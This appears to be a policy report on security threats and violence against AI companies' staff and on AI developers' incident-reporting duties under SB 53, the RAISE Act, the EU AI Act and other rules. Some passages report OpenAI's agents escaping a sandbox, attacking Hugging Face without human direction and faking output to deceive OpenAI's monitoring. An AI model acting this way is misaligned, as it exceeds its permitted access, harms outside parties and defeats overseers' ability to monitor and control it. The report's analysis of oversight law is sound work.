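Google questioned Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on its AI data centres, before the FBI became involved. It had learned in December 2023 that he had uploaded confidential files to a personal account. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* gives the prosecutors' account of what happened next. Ding told an internal investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. That week he had a colleague scan his badge to make it look as though he was in the office, and soon afterwards he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned.

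Google then discovered that he had presented his own start-up to investors at a conference in China. The FBI obtained search warrants and arrested him in March 2024, on the day the US Justice Department announced the charges. The public heard about the theft about three months after Google began asking questions. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him of taking thousands of pages of Google's confidential AI documents for China's benefit, according to Reuters.

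The questioning alerted Ding, who might have fled before the FBI arrested him. The evidence survived partly because he had put the files in a Google account, which investigators could search. In OpenAI's case, the recordings were on Alfozan's own laptop, where he could have deleted them, so warning him could have done more damage.

Ding's jury had to decide whether he stole trade secrets, while Alfozan's will have to decide whether he used, or tried to use, a device to intercept conversations. Convicting Alfozan would not establish whether he stole anything or who, if anyone, he meant to give the recordings to.

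### How officials used the case, and the suspect's nationality

Senior officials have described the case in much broader terms than the charge. Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke of an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications from OpenAI". FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). The same US attorney's office previously charged two former Twitter employees with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia, according to the US Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*. The office has not brought that charge against Alfozan.

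Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why "winning the global super intelligence race" mattered for national security. That doesn't follow, because a recorder in a meeting room is a reason to improve security rather than to develop AI faster. Some of the staff who spoke to Reuters thought OpenAI had neglected security because of the race.

Alfozan's nationality mattered in court because the judge had to decide whether he might leave the country and whether a government might help him. It was much less useful to the public. The officials' description of him as "a Saudi national" is accurate, but he had been a permanent US resident since 2020 and had worked at American technology companies for years. His lawyer asked people not to make assumptions based on his nationality.

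OpenAI left his name out of its statement. According to Antena 3, he was the company's only Saudi employee, so even an anonymous reference to a Saudi engineer would have identified him to his colleagues. Mentioning a suspect's nationality could also make people less trusting of Saudis at other companies and of foreign colleagues at OpenAI. Employees who fear suspicion may be less willing to report an approach from a foreign official, which a security team needs to know about. None of the reports on this case documents such effects, but OpenAI could reduce the risk by describing what a suspect did and what access he had, and leaving his nationality to the court documents.

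## Threats and violence against AI companies' staff

OpenAI could stay silent about the recorder while the FBI investigated because nobody was in physical danger. But when an armed man may be heading to an office, the people inside need to know within minutes, before anyone has time to verify the report.

### The lockdown at OpenAI in November 2025

Shortly before 11 a.m. on 21 November 2025, San Francisco police received a call about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. A recording of police radio included his name and an allegation that he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites.

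WIRED reported the incident using messages from OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside. Its communications team named the man, posted three photographs of him and wrote that he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". A senior member of the security team later said there was no sign of an active threat. The company told employees to take off their badges when they left and to avoid wearing its logo.

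WIRED did not name the man, but Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence, identified him as Sam Kirchner, one of its founders. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member that week and renounced nonviolence. It had expelled him and told the police it was worried about the safety of AI developers. That Friday, its members found his home unlocked and empty, and the group alerted security teams at the major AI companies.

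The evidence of a threat was second-hand. Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", according to Fortune (2026), but Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. None of these accounts mentions an attack or a charge over the threat. A court issued a warrant for Kirchner that day because he had missed a hearing in a separate trespass case, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*.

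OpenAI was still right to warn its staff. A false alarm would worry them for an afternoon, and a receptionist can't recognise somebody described only as "an activist". But sharing Kirchner's name and photographs exposed him to an accusation he had no chance to answer, which is a good reason to send a correction just as widely if the report proves wrong. OpenAI gave WIRED no statement before publication, but the magazine was able to publish the story anyway because it had the Slack messages. A company with thousands of employees should assume that a suspect may read whatever it sends to staff.

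### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, early on 10 April 2026. It set fire to a gate, and guards put out the flames. Less than an hour later, Moreno-Gama allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

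OpenAI confirmed the attack that day. It kept its offices open, told staff to expect more police, and asked them not to let anyone follow them into the building.

*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) describes what police found on the defendant, including kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning". The document called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names with purported addresses.

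Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm. US law counts a firebomb as a firearm, so the second charge doesn't mean he had a gun. State prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a guard, and with attempted arson. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press story.

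The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that his lawyer blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

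Two days after the firebomb, someone fired a gun from a car near Altman's house. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home* (2026) called this a second attack, but police arrested two people and booked them for negligently firing a gun. Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026) notes that the police announcement mentioned neither Altman nor a motive. The car reportedly stopped in front of his property, which is suspicious but doesn't show that opposition to OpenAI motivated the shooting.

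### Threats against Anthropic

On 15 April a man followed an employee through a door at Anthropic's headquarters. He showed a guard an envelope marked with an executive's name and said that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt or arrested. The public learned of the incident in July, when The Wall Street Journal, which had seen records of it, reported it in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*.

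The Journal also found two threats in police records. In April a man who had applied for a job under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children to punish what he called the theft of his work. He said he didn't really want to hurt anyone. In June a man in Oklahoma who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to the office with a pistol.

In a later case, a man in South Korea told Anthropic's chatbot Claude on 24 November 2026 that he would blow up the company's headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* reports that Anthropic gave his messages and user information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Officers searched his home on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby, and found nothing dangerous. He said he had been joking out of frustration with Claude's answers. The Straits Times' *Police raid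 South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* reports that police closed the case, while IBTimes UK reports that charges were still under review.

| Case | Who made it public | How soon | What staff are known to have been told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to OpenAI, November 2025 | WIRED, then Stop AI | Same day | The man's name and photographs, and to stay inside |
| Firebomb at Altman's home, April 2026 | OpenAI and the press | Same day | To expect police and let nobody follow them in |
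| Threats to Anthropic, April to June 2026 | The Wall Street Journal | One to three months | Nothing specific, though Anthropic says it regularly updates staff on threats |
| Threat typed into Claude, November 2026 | South Korean police and media | Nine days | Unknown |

Anthropic's silence in the spring seems reasonable, because the public could not have acted on the news and a man demanding a refund may have wanted attention. Anthropic's employees had a much stronger claim to be told about someone who had already got into the lobby.

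### Whom to warn, and what to leave out

A warning about an attacker has to go out before the facts are clear, whereas a company can usually spend a few hours investigating a data breach before it notifies anyone. The warning should therefore be short and cover what the attacker looks like, where he may be, and what to do. It should leave out executives' movements, home addresses and the number of guards. A home address remains dangerous to disclose after an arrest because the family still lives there, unlike a software flaw, which becomes mostly harmless to describe once everyone has installed the fix.

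Prosecutors followed this principle in the Altman case. Their announcement labelled the house "location 1" and described the list of executives without reproducing it. The complaint named neither Altman nor OpenAI, though Global News reports that both confirmed they were the targets. Altman himself chose to post a photograph of his husband and child, which he hoped would discourage another attacker. That was a decision for him and his family, and a company shouldn't make it for an employee.

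The other people on Moreno-Gama's list, including those at rival companies, needed a private warning because his arrest did not necessarily end the danger to them. Two months later, police were still trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). This became public only because the San Francisco Chronicle obtained records. The call may have been innocent, but police had reason to tell the people on the list about it in confidence.

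Security teams can't wait for an explicit threat before acting. In *Assassination in the United States* (1999), Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent people in the US. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. Investigators therefore look for behaviour such as researching a target, getting a weapon or turning up at an office. The study had no comparison group of people who behaved in alarming ways but never attacked anyone, so it can't show how often such signs are false alarms.

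Anthropic told the Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and that it already knew of several of the people it reported to police. This fits the research, but a list of worrying people can easily grow to include mere critics. Krištopaitytė (2026) makes a more serious claim in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. Anthropic could partly address this concern by publishing its criteria for adding and removing people, without naming anyone.

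A mistaken report can lead police to search someone's home, as in the Korean case, over what the man says was a joke. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose user information without a court order when it reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. It has not explained why this conversation qualified. A promise to send explosives as cargo is specific enough to justify a call to the police, but users could better judge the policy if Anthropic published how many such reports it makes and how many turn out to be false alarms.

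### Does publicity encourage imitation?

In his document, Moreno-Gama asked others to join him, presumably hoping for imitators. Liferaft, a company that scans the internet for threats, told the Journal that online threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May, then fell somewhat in June. This is weak evidence of imitation because the period began six weeks before the firebomb and included layoffs that companies attributed to AI, and because Liferaft sells monitoring to worried companies.

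Researchers have studied the question more carefully for mass killings. Sherry Towers and colleagues, in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015), fitted a statistical model to the dates of American attacks. They estimated that each mass killing with firearms led to at least 0.3 more on average, with the extra risk lasting about 13 days. But they did not measure news coverage directly, so they could not show that publicity was the cause. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek (2018) examined mass killings from 2006 to 2013 and concluded that the apparent clusters could be due to chance. Both studies are an uncertain guide to attacks on executives, which are much rarer.

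Because the evidence is so mixed, it makes sense to leave out details that might attract imitators and that nobody else needs. The public had good reason to know about the attack on Altman's home and the charges. It had less need to see the photographs in the federal announcement, which show Moreno-Gama approaching the house, throwing the firebomb and running away, and prosecutors could have saved them for the trial.

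### Protest, civil disobedience and violence

Most people who oppose AI companies break no laws. PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, says its volunteers must sign a commitment to remain nonviolent and obey the law. It does not allow signs that show blood, and it assigns someone to keep the pavement clear during protests.

Stop AI practises civil disobedience, openly breaking laws without violence to make a political point. According to PauseAI US, Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal actions such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Police arrested protesters for locking those doors in February 2025. Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn faced trial for trespass. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that police arrested Reichstadter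 again for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from the building.

Stop AI says its members have a "right of necessity" to break a lesser law to prevent an imminent threat to life. Its defence wanted Altman to testify. In November 2025 a man jumped on stage to serve Altman with a subpoena, and Stop AI said the man was from its public defender. Particle.news reports that the court postponed the trial and left the trial judge to decide whether Altman had to appear.

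The blockades continued in 2026. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters, and police arrested at least four, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Earlier, in August, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation. The headline *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) makes this sit-in sound more like an assault.

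Blocking a door can be dangerous because people inside may need to get out quickly, but it is very different from throwing a firebomb. A security team that treats the two alike will frighten its own staff and learn less from protesters. Stop AI's members were among the first to worry that Kirchner might hurt someone, and they told both the police and the companies.

### Blaming a movement

AI companies have an interest in linking their critics to violence, since this makes the criticism easier to dismiss, and the critics have an interest in denying any link. According to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026), Altman suggested that a critical New Yorker profile may have played a role in the attack, but the timing makes this doubtful. The profile appeared in the week of the attack, and by Maxwell's account Moreno-Gama had checked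 into his San Francisco hotel by Monday of that week, 6 April. He had also been writing about human extinction since at least January.

Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, written after the Kirchner case, argues that if people hear often enough that a company is going to kill everyone, some will conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. This is plausible, and Moreno-Gama's writings on "impending extinction" fit it. But a warning about extinction may be sincere, and even correct, without being a call for violence. It would be unreasonable to ask people who believe the risk is real to stop talking about it, but fair to ask them to reject violence clearly.

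After the April attack, PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had joined its public forum on Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no other involvement. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes one of the messages, from December: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator had warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages as part of a routine ban, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them. Deleting them would have looked like a cover-up, even if it was innocent.

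Besides PauseAI's server, Moreno-Gama used a Discord server called Stop AI, where Mills's colleagues had found him months earlier, according to *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman* (Mills, 2026). Posting on a group's server doesn't make someone a member. Kirchner had a much closer link to Stop AI because he helped found it, but the group says it expelled him and warned the police.

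News reports can also omit the conditions that officials attach to their statements. In the federal announcement, US Attorney Craig Missakian promised to treat the Altman attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama was trying to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press story carried by Newsmax quotes the promise without that condition.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Fortune that violent groups are easy to confuse with groups that want regulation or a pause. Some people who threaten AI companies belong to neither group. The two men in Anthropic's police records were angry about a refund and allegedly stolen work, and the man in South Korea was annoyed with a chatbot.

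## What the law requires developers to report

No federal law in the United States requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). Anthropic, for example, was free to decide whether to call the FBI about the man who threatened its headquarters. Developers have some reporting duties under state law, European law, and general rules on data breaches and listed companies, but these mostly depend on who was hurt, whose personal details were involved, and whether the company's shares are publicly traded.

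California's AI safety law would not require a developer to tell the state that one of its engineers had copied the weights of its best model onto a personal drive, if he took no personal data and nobody was hurt.

### The main duties

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Binding since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if danger is imminent | Up to $1 million | January 2026 |
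| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay, which the Code of Practice turns into 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
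| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (US rule for listed companies) | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | The public, through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No fixed sum | December 2023 |
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | A breach of personal data | 72 hours | The data protection authority, and the people concerned if the risk to them is high | Up to 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher | May 2018 |
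| California's data-breach law | Theft of certain kinds of personal data | 30 days | The people concerned, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Mainly lawsuits | 30-day limit since January 2026 |
| CIRCIA (US law on attacks on critical infrastructure) | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Subpoena, then court enforcement | Once a final rule takes effect |

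All of these except Form 8-K can apply to privately owned companies. Form 8-K applies only to companies that report to the SEC, mainly those with publicly traded shares.

### California's definition of a critical safety incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its reporting duty applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The duty would therefore not cover Fireworks, Cursor or Notion unless they trained models on that scale themselves, no matter how sensitive the material they hold for others is.

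The full text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gets into a frontier model's weights without authorisation, alters them or exfiltrates them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
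- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

Because of the injury condition, a developer need not report a theft of weights when it happens. If the thief uses the model months later and someone is hurt as a result, the developer must report the theft within 15 days of discovering this. By then it is too late for the state to help find the copy or warn other developers about the thief. The developer may also never learn that its stolen model led to the injury.

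*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the condition to amendments made shortly before the bill passed. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had yet occurred.

There are good reasons to limit what developers must report, but they don't justify leaving out exfiltration. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". "Unauthorised access" could include an employee opening a folder by mistake, and the state has no use for hundreds of such reports. But nobody has publicly confirmed even one theft of a leading closed model's weights, so a duty to report such thefts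 would hardly overwhelm the office.

A lawyer might try to fit the engineer's copying under catastrophic risk instead. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. Property can be intangible, and a leading model could well be worth more than $1 billion. But the model itself must do something in the incident, namely:

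- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A model has done none of these things when an engineer copies it. The developer also couldn't cite a fall in its own value, because equity losses don't count as property damage, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

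The 24-hour deadline has the same weakness. It applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the theft of a model doesn't count as a critical safety incident until it has injured somebody. If a developer learned that a thief was about to use its stolen model against a hospital, it would have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone beforehand. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, but an emergency deadline ought to cover this case.

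The law would not have required developers to report the earlier cases either. The hacker who got into OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 did not reach its models. xAI blamed an employee for changes to Grok's system prompt, which isn't part of the weights. Sabotage like that at ByteDance could alter a frontier model's weights, but developers would have to report it only if it led to an injury. The recorder at OpenAI and the firebomb at Sam Altman's home did not involve a frontier model.

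### The exception for evaluations

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several reports said OpenAI had no duty to tell the state because of SB 53's evaluation exception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local also says the reporting duty covers only incidents outside an evaluation.

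The exception in the statute is much narrower. It appears only in the clause on deception, so it could not excuse a developer from reporting a test in which its model injured someone. It also covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to make its agents hack, so the exception probably doesn't apply if an agent deceives its developer during such a test.

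Some exception makes sense because developers deliberately test whether their models will deceive them, and they might test less if they had to report every positive result to the state. This reason doesn't apply to deception that a developer wasn't looking for, which is more worrying because nobody planned for it.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right about injury and catastrophic harm. Deception is less clear, because the faked output that METR and Redwood's researchers reported 16 days later may well count as a deceptive technique against OpenAI's monitoring.

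This would not settle the matter, because the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the faked commands the researchers saw were only small tests. But the agents had already attacked another company without human direction, which is conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk covers. A regulator could reasonably decide either way, but it would need the evidence that OpenAI gave its outside reviewers.

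### What California does with a report

A report to the Office of Emergency Services must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was connected with internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) criticises the state AI laws for requiring reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. A case involving an insider could depend on login records and a file's history, which the company could have deleted by the time an official asked for them.

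Incident reports are exempt from requests under California's public-records law. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not require the developer to tell affected parties or the public.

Because reports are confidential, a developer can tell the state about an intruder without alerting the intruder, which removes much of the excuse for not reporting. But the law doesn't provide for the office to warn other developers directly. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents, anonymised and combined, but this will come too late to help a company facing the same attacker. Because so few companies train frontier models, the office may also have to leave out most details to keep readers from guessing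 which company reported an incident.

The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computers. Detecting violations is a bigger problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan voiced a similar doubt at the August hearing, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

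She may have been describing companies that had nothing to report, since she also said that none of them had met the law's thresholds when it passed. But outsiders can't tell whether companies had no reportable incidents in a given year or decided that the incidents they had weren't reportable.

Some of SB 53's other rules could indirectly reveal an incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by outsiders and staff. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer whose engineer had copied the weights could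 therefore stay silent, but it would take a legal risk by assuring the public that its weights were secure.

SB 53 also protects employees who report violations. Those whose job is to handle critical safety incidents can report catastrophic risks even when the company hasn't broken any law. The engineer's colleagues might be the first to know about the copied weights, but only some of them could safely tell the state. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that this puts too much of the burden on individuals, because developers need not report the specifics of a danger until it has caused harm. They add that lawmakers cut protections for outside evaluators at the last minute, so a company can use a non-disclosure agreement to keep an evaluator quiet.

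### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have required developers to report theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53. The act's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but the copied weights probably fall outside the amended definition of a reportable incident, in which case the deadline would not apply.

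Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Laws that pass in the state's spring session normally take effect the following January, so SB 315 probably binds developers from 2027. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the Illinois and New York laws similar to California's, and says California's law sets a high bar for reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes these laws, and bills in Michigan and other states, as signs of an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. Any state law that uses California's definition will have the same gap.

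### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The act defines a serious incident by the harm to which it leads, directly or indirectly:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
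- infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Weight theft isn't on this list. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025 to help providers comply, is much more explicit. Its deadlines for a first report depend on what happened:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
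| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers have longer to report a death than a stolen model. It may take a while to establish that a model contributed to a death, while a company that finds its weights stolen already knows what happened. An early report is also more useful when a thief still has a copy.

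Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the act, but it could argue that the copying of a model's weights is not a serious incident until it harms someone.

Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the reporting duty depends on one definition, which it urges regulators to interpret in light of the law's purpose. It gives two examples of incidents regulators may have missed. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code packages. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about the June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. If so, clearer official guidance would help more than higher fines.

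### Form 8-K and a delay for national security

Form 8-K is the notice a listed US company files when something important happens. Under Item 1.05, which the SEC adopted in 2023, the company must disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is "material", meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide whether the incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it, and must file within four business days of deciding that it is.

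The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It need not include technical details that would hinder the response. Incidents include unauthorized copying of files by employees as well as attacks by outside hackers. For a company whose value depends largely on one model, theft of that model's weights would almost certainly be material. Copying a small prototype might not be, even if the prototype were dangerous, because investors are mainly concerned with financial effects.

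OpenAI was privately held when the hacker got into its staff forum, so this rule could not have forced it to announce that theft. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's owner) and Meta are publicly traded, as Anthropic has been since November 2026.

The thief can read a public filing too, so the rule lets a company delay it if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. A request from local police or an FBI agent working on the case is not enough. The first delay lasts up to 30 days and can be extended by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, the Attorney General can add a further 60 days.

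OpenAI waited 13 days to disclose the recorder in its conference room. A listed company that had decided such an incident was material would have had four business days to get the Attorney General's agreement to wait that long. Requiring outside approval for a delay is a sensible safeguard for stolen weights too. Investigators may need time to recover a copy before the thief passes it on, but someone other than the company decides whether that justifies a delay.

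### Personal data and critical infrastructure

The duty to report data breaches is the oldest of these duties and the one companies know best. Under the GDPR, a company must tell its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. California gives companies 30 days to tell affected residents, or longer if the police say that a notice would impede an investigation.

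California's law covers particular combinations of data, such as a name with a Social Security number or an email address with its password, while the GDPR defines personal data much more broadly. The attacker who broke into Mixpanel took no passwords, so OpenAI may have had no duty under California's law to notify those affected.

Under these laws, whether a company must give notice depends on whether an attacker took customer data. This helps explain why companies check for that first, as OpenAI did in 2023.

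Stolen model weights can also expose personal data, because a model can memorise personal details from its training data. European data protection authorities said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to notify those authorities about stolen weights even if the thief took no customer files.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) could eventually cover many of the remaining cases. Congress passed it in 2022 and left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write the reporting rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for a final version, and then aimed for May 2026. Companies have no duty to report under the act until a final rule takes effect.

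Under the 2024 proposal, companies above a certain size in critical sectors, including information technology, would report any substantial loss of confidentiality. A large AI developer would therefore probably have to report the theft of its model weights. Reports would be exempt from public-records requests, and regulators could not use them to punish the company that filed them. CISA could also pass on anonymised warnings, which would be especially useful if the same thief had approached staff at several developers.

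### Who must hear about the copied weights

| Rule | Must the developer report the copying? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No | Nobody has been hurt |
| RAISE Act, New York | Probably not, even after it takes effect in 2027 | Its amended definition follows California's closely |
| SB 315, Illinois | Uncertain | It depends on whether an injury is needed, as in California |
| EU AI Act alone | Arguably not | Copying isn't one of the listed harms |
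| EU Code of Practice | Yes, within five days, if the developer signed it | The code names exfiltration of weights |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Yes, within four business days of finding it material, if the company is listed | Investors would want to know |
| GDPR and California's data-breach law | No | The engineer took no personal data |
| CIRCIA | Probably, within 72 hours, once a final rule like the proposed one takes effect | The company has lost confidential information |

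A private American developer that has not signed the European code could therefore keep the incident secret. A developer that has signed would have to tell EU officials, but not California or US federal officials. If the engineer then used the model to hurt someone, the company would have to report it to California within 15 days of finding out.

This covers only duties to come forward. Once investigators are asking questions, hiding an incident from them can be a crime.

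### Proposals to change SB 53

According to Mission Local, OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but publicly called for a stronger SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. A company gives up little by supporting a duty to report what it has already published. Still, a developer's support makes it harder for others in the industry to argue that wider reporting is unworkable.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED that he still considers SB 53 a strong law but that it needs more work. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

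Newsom ordered a review on 18 September and asked for the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Two months later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting, compulsory independent oversight and a power to shut models down in an emergency. Four outside experts advised on the recommendations.

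A California plan would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and is campaigning for the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would also have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

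Removing the injury condition for loss of control would fix the problem that the Hugging Face attack exposed. But it might not help with the copied weights, because an engineer who steals a model has not caused the developer to lose control of it in that sense. Neither the governor's announcement nor these two accounts of the plan mention stolen weights. Lawmakers could close this gap by also removing the injury condition for exfiltration, while keeping some limit for mere access so that minor mistakes don't have to be reported.

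Some reports filed under a 48-hour deadline will contain errors, just as Fireworks' first notice to Notion was wrong about what had been exposed. These errors are tolerable when the reports go to a government office in confidence and the company can correct them. The same deadline would be a worse rule for public announcements.

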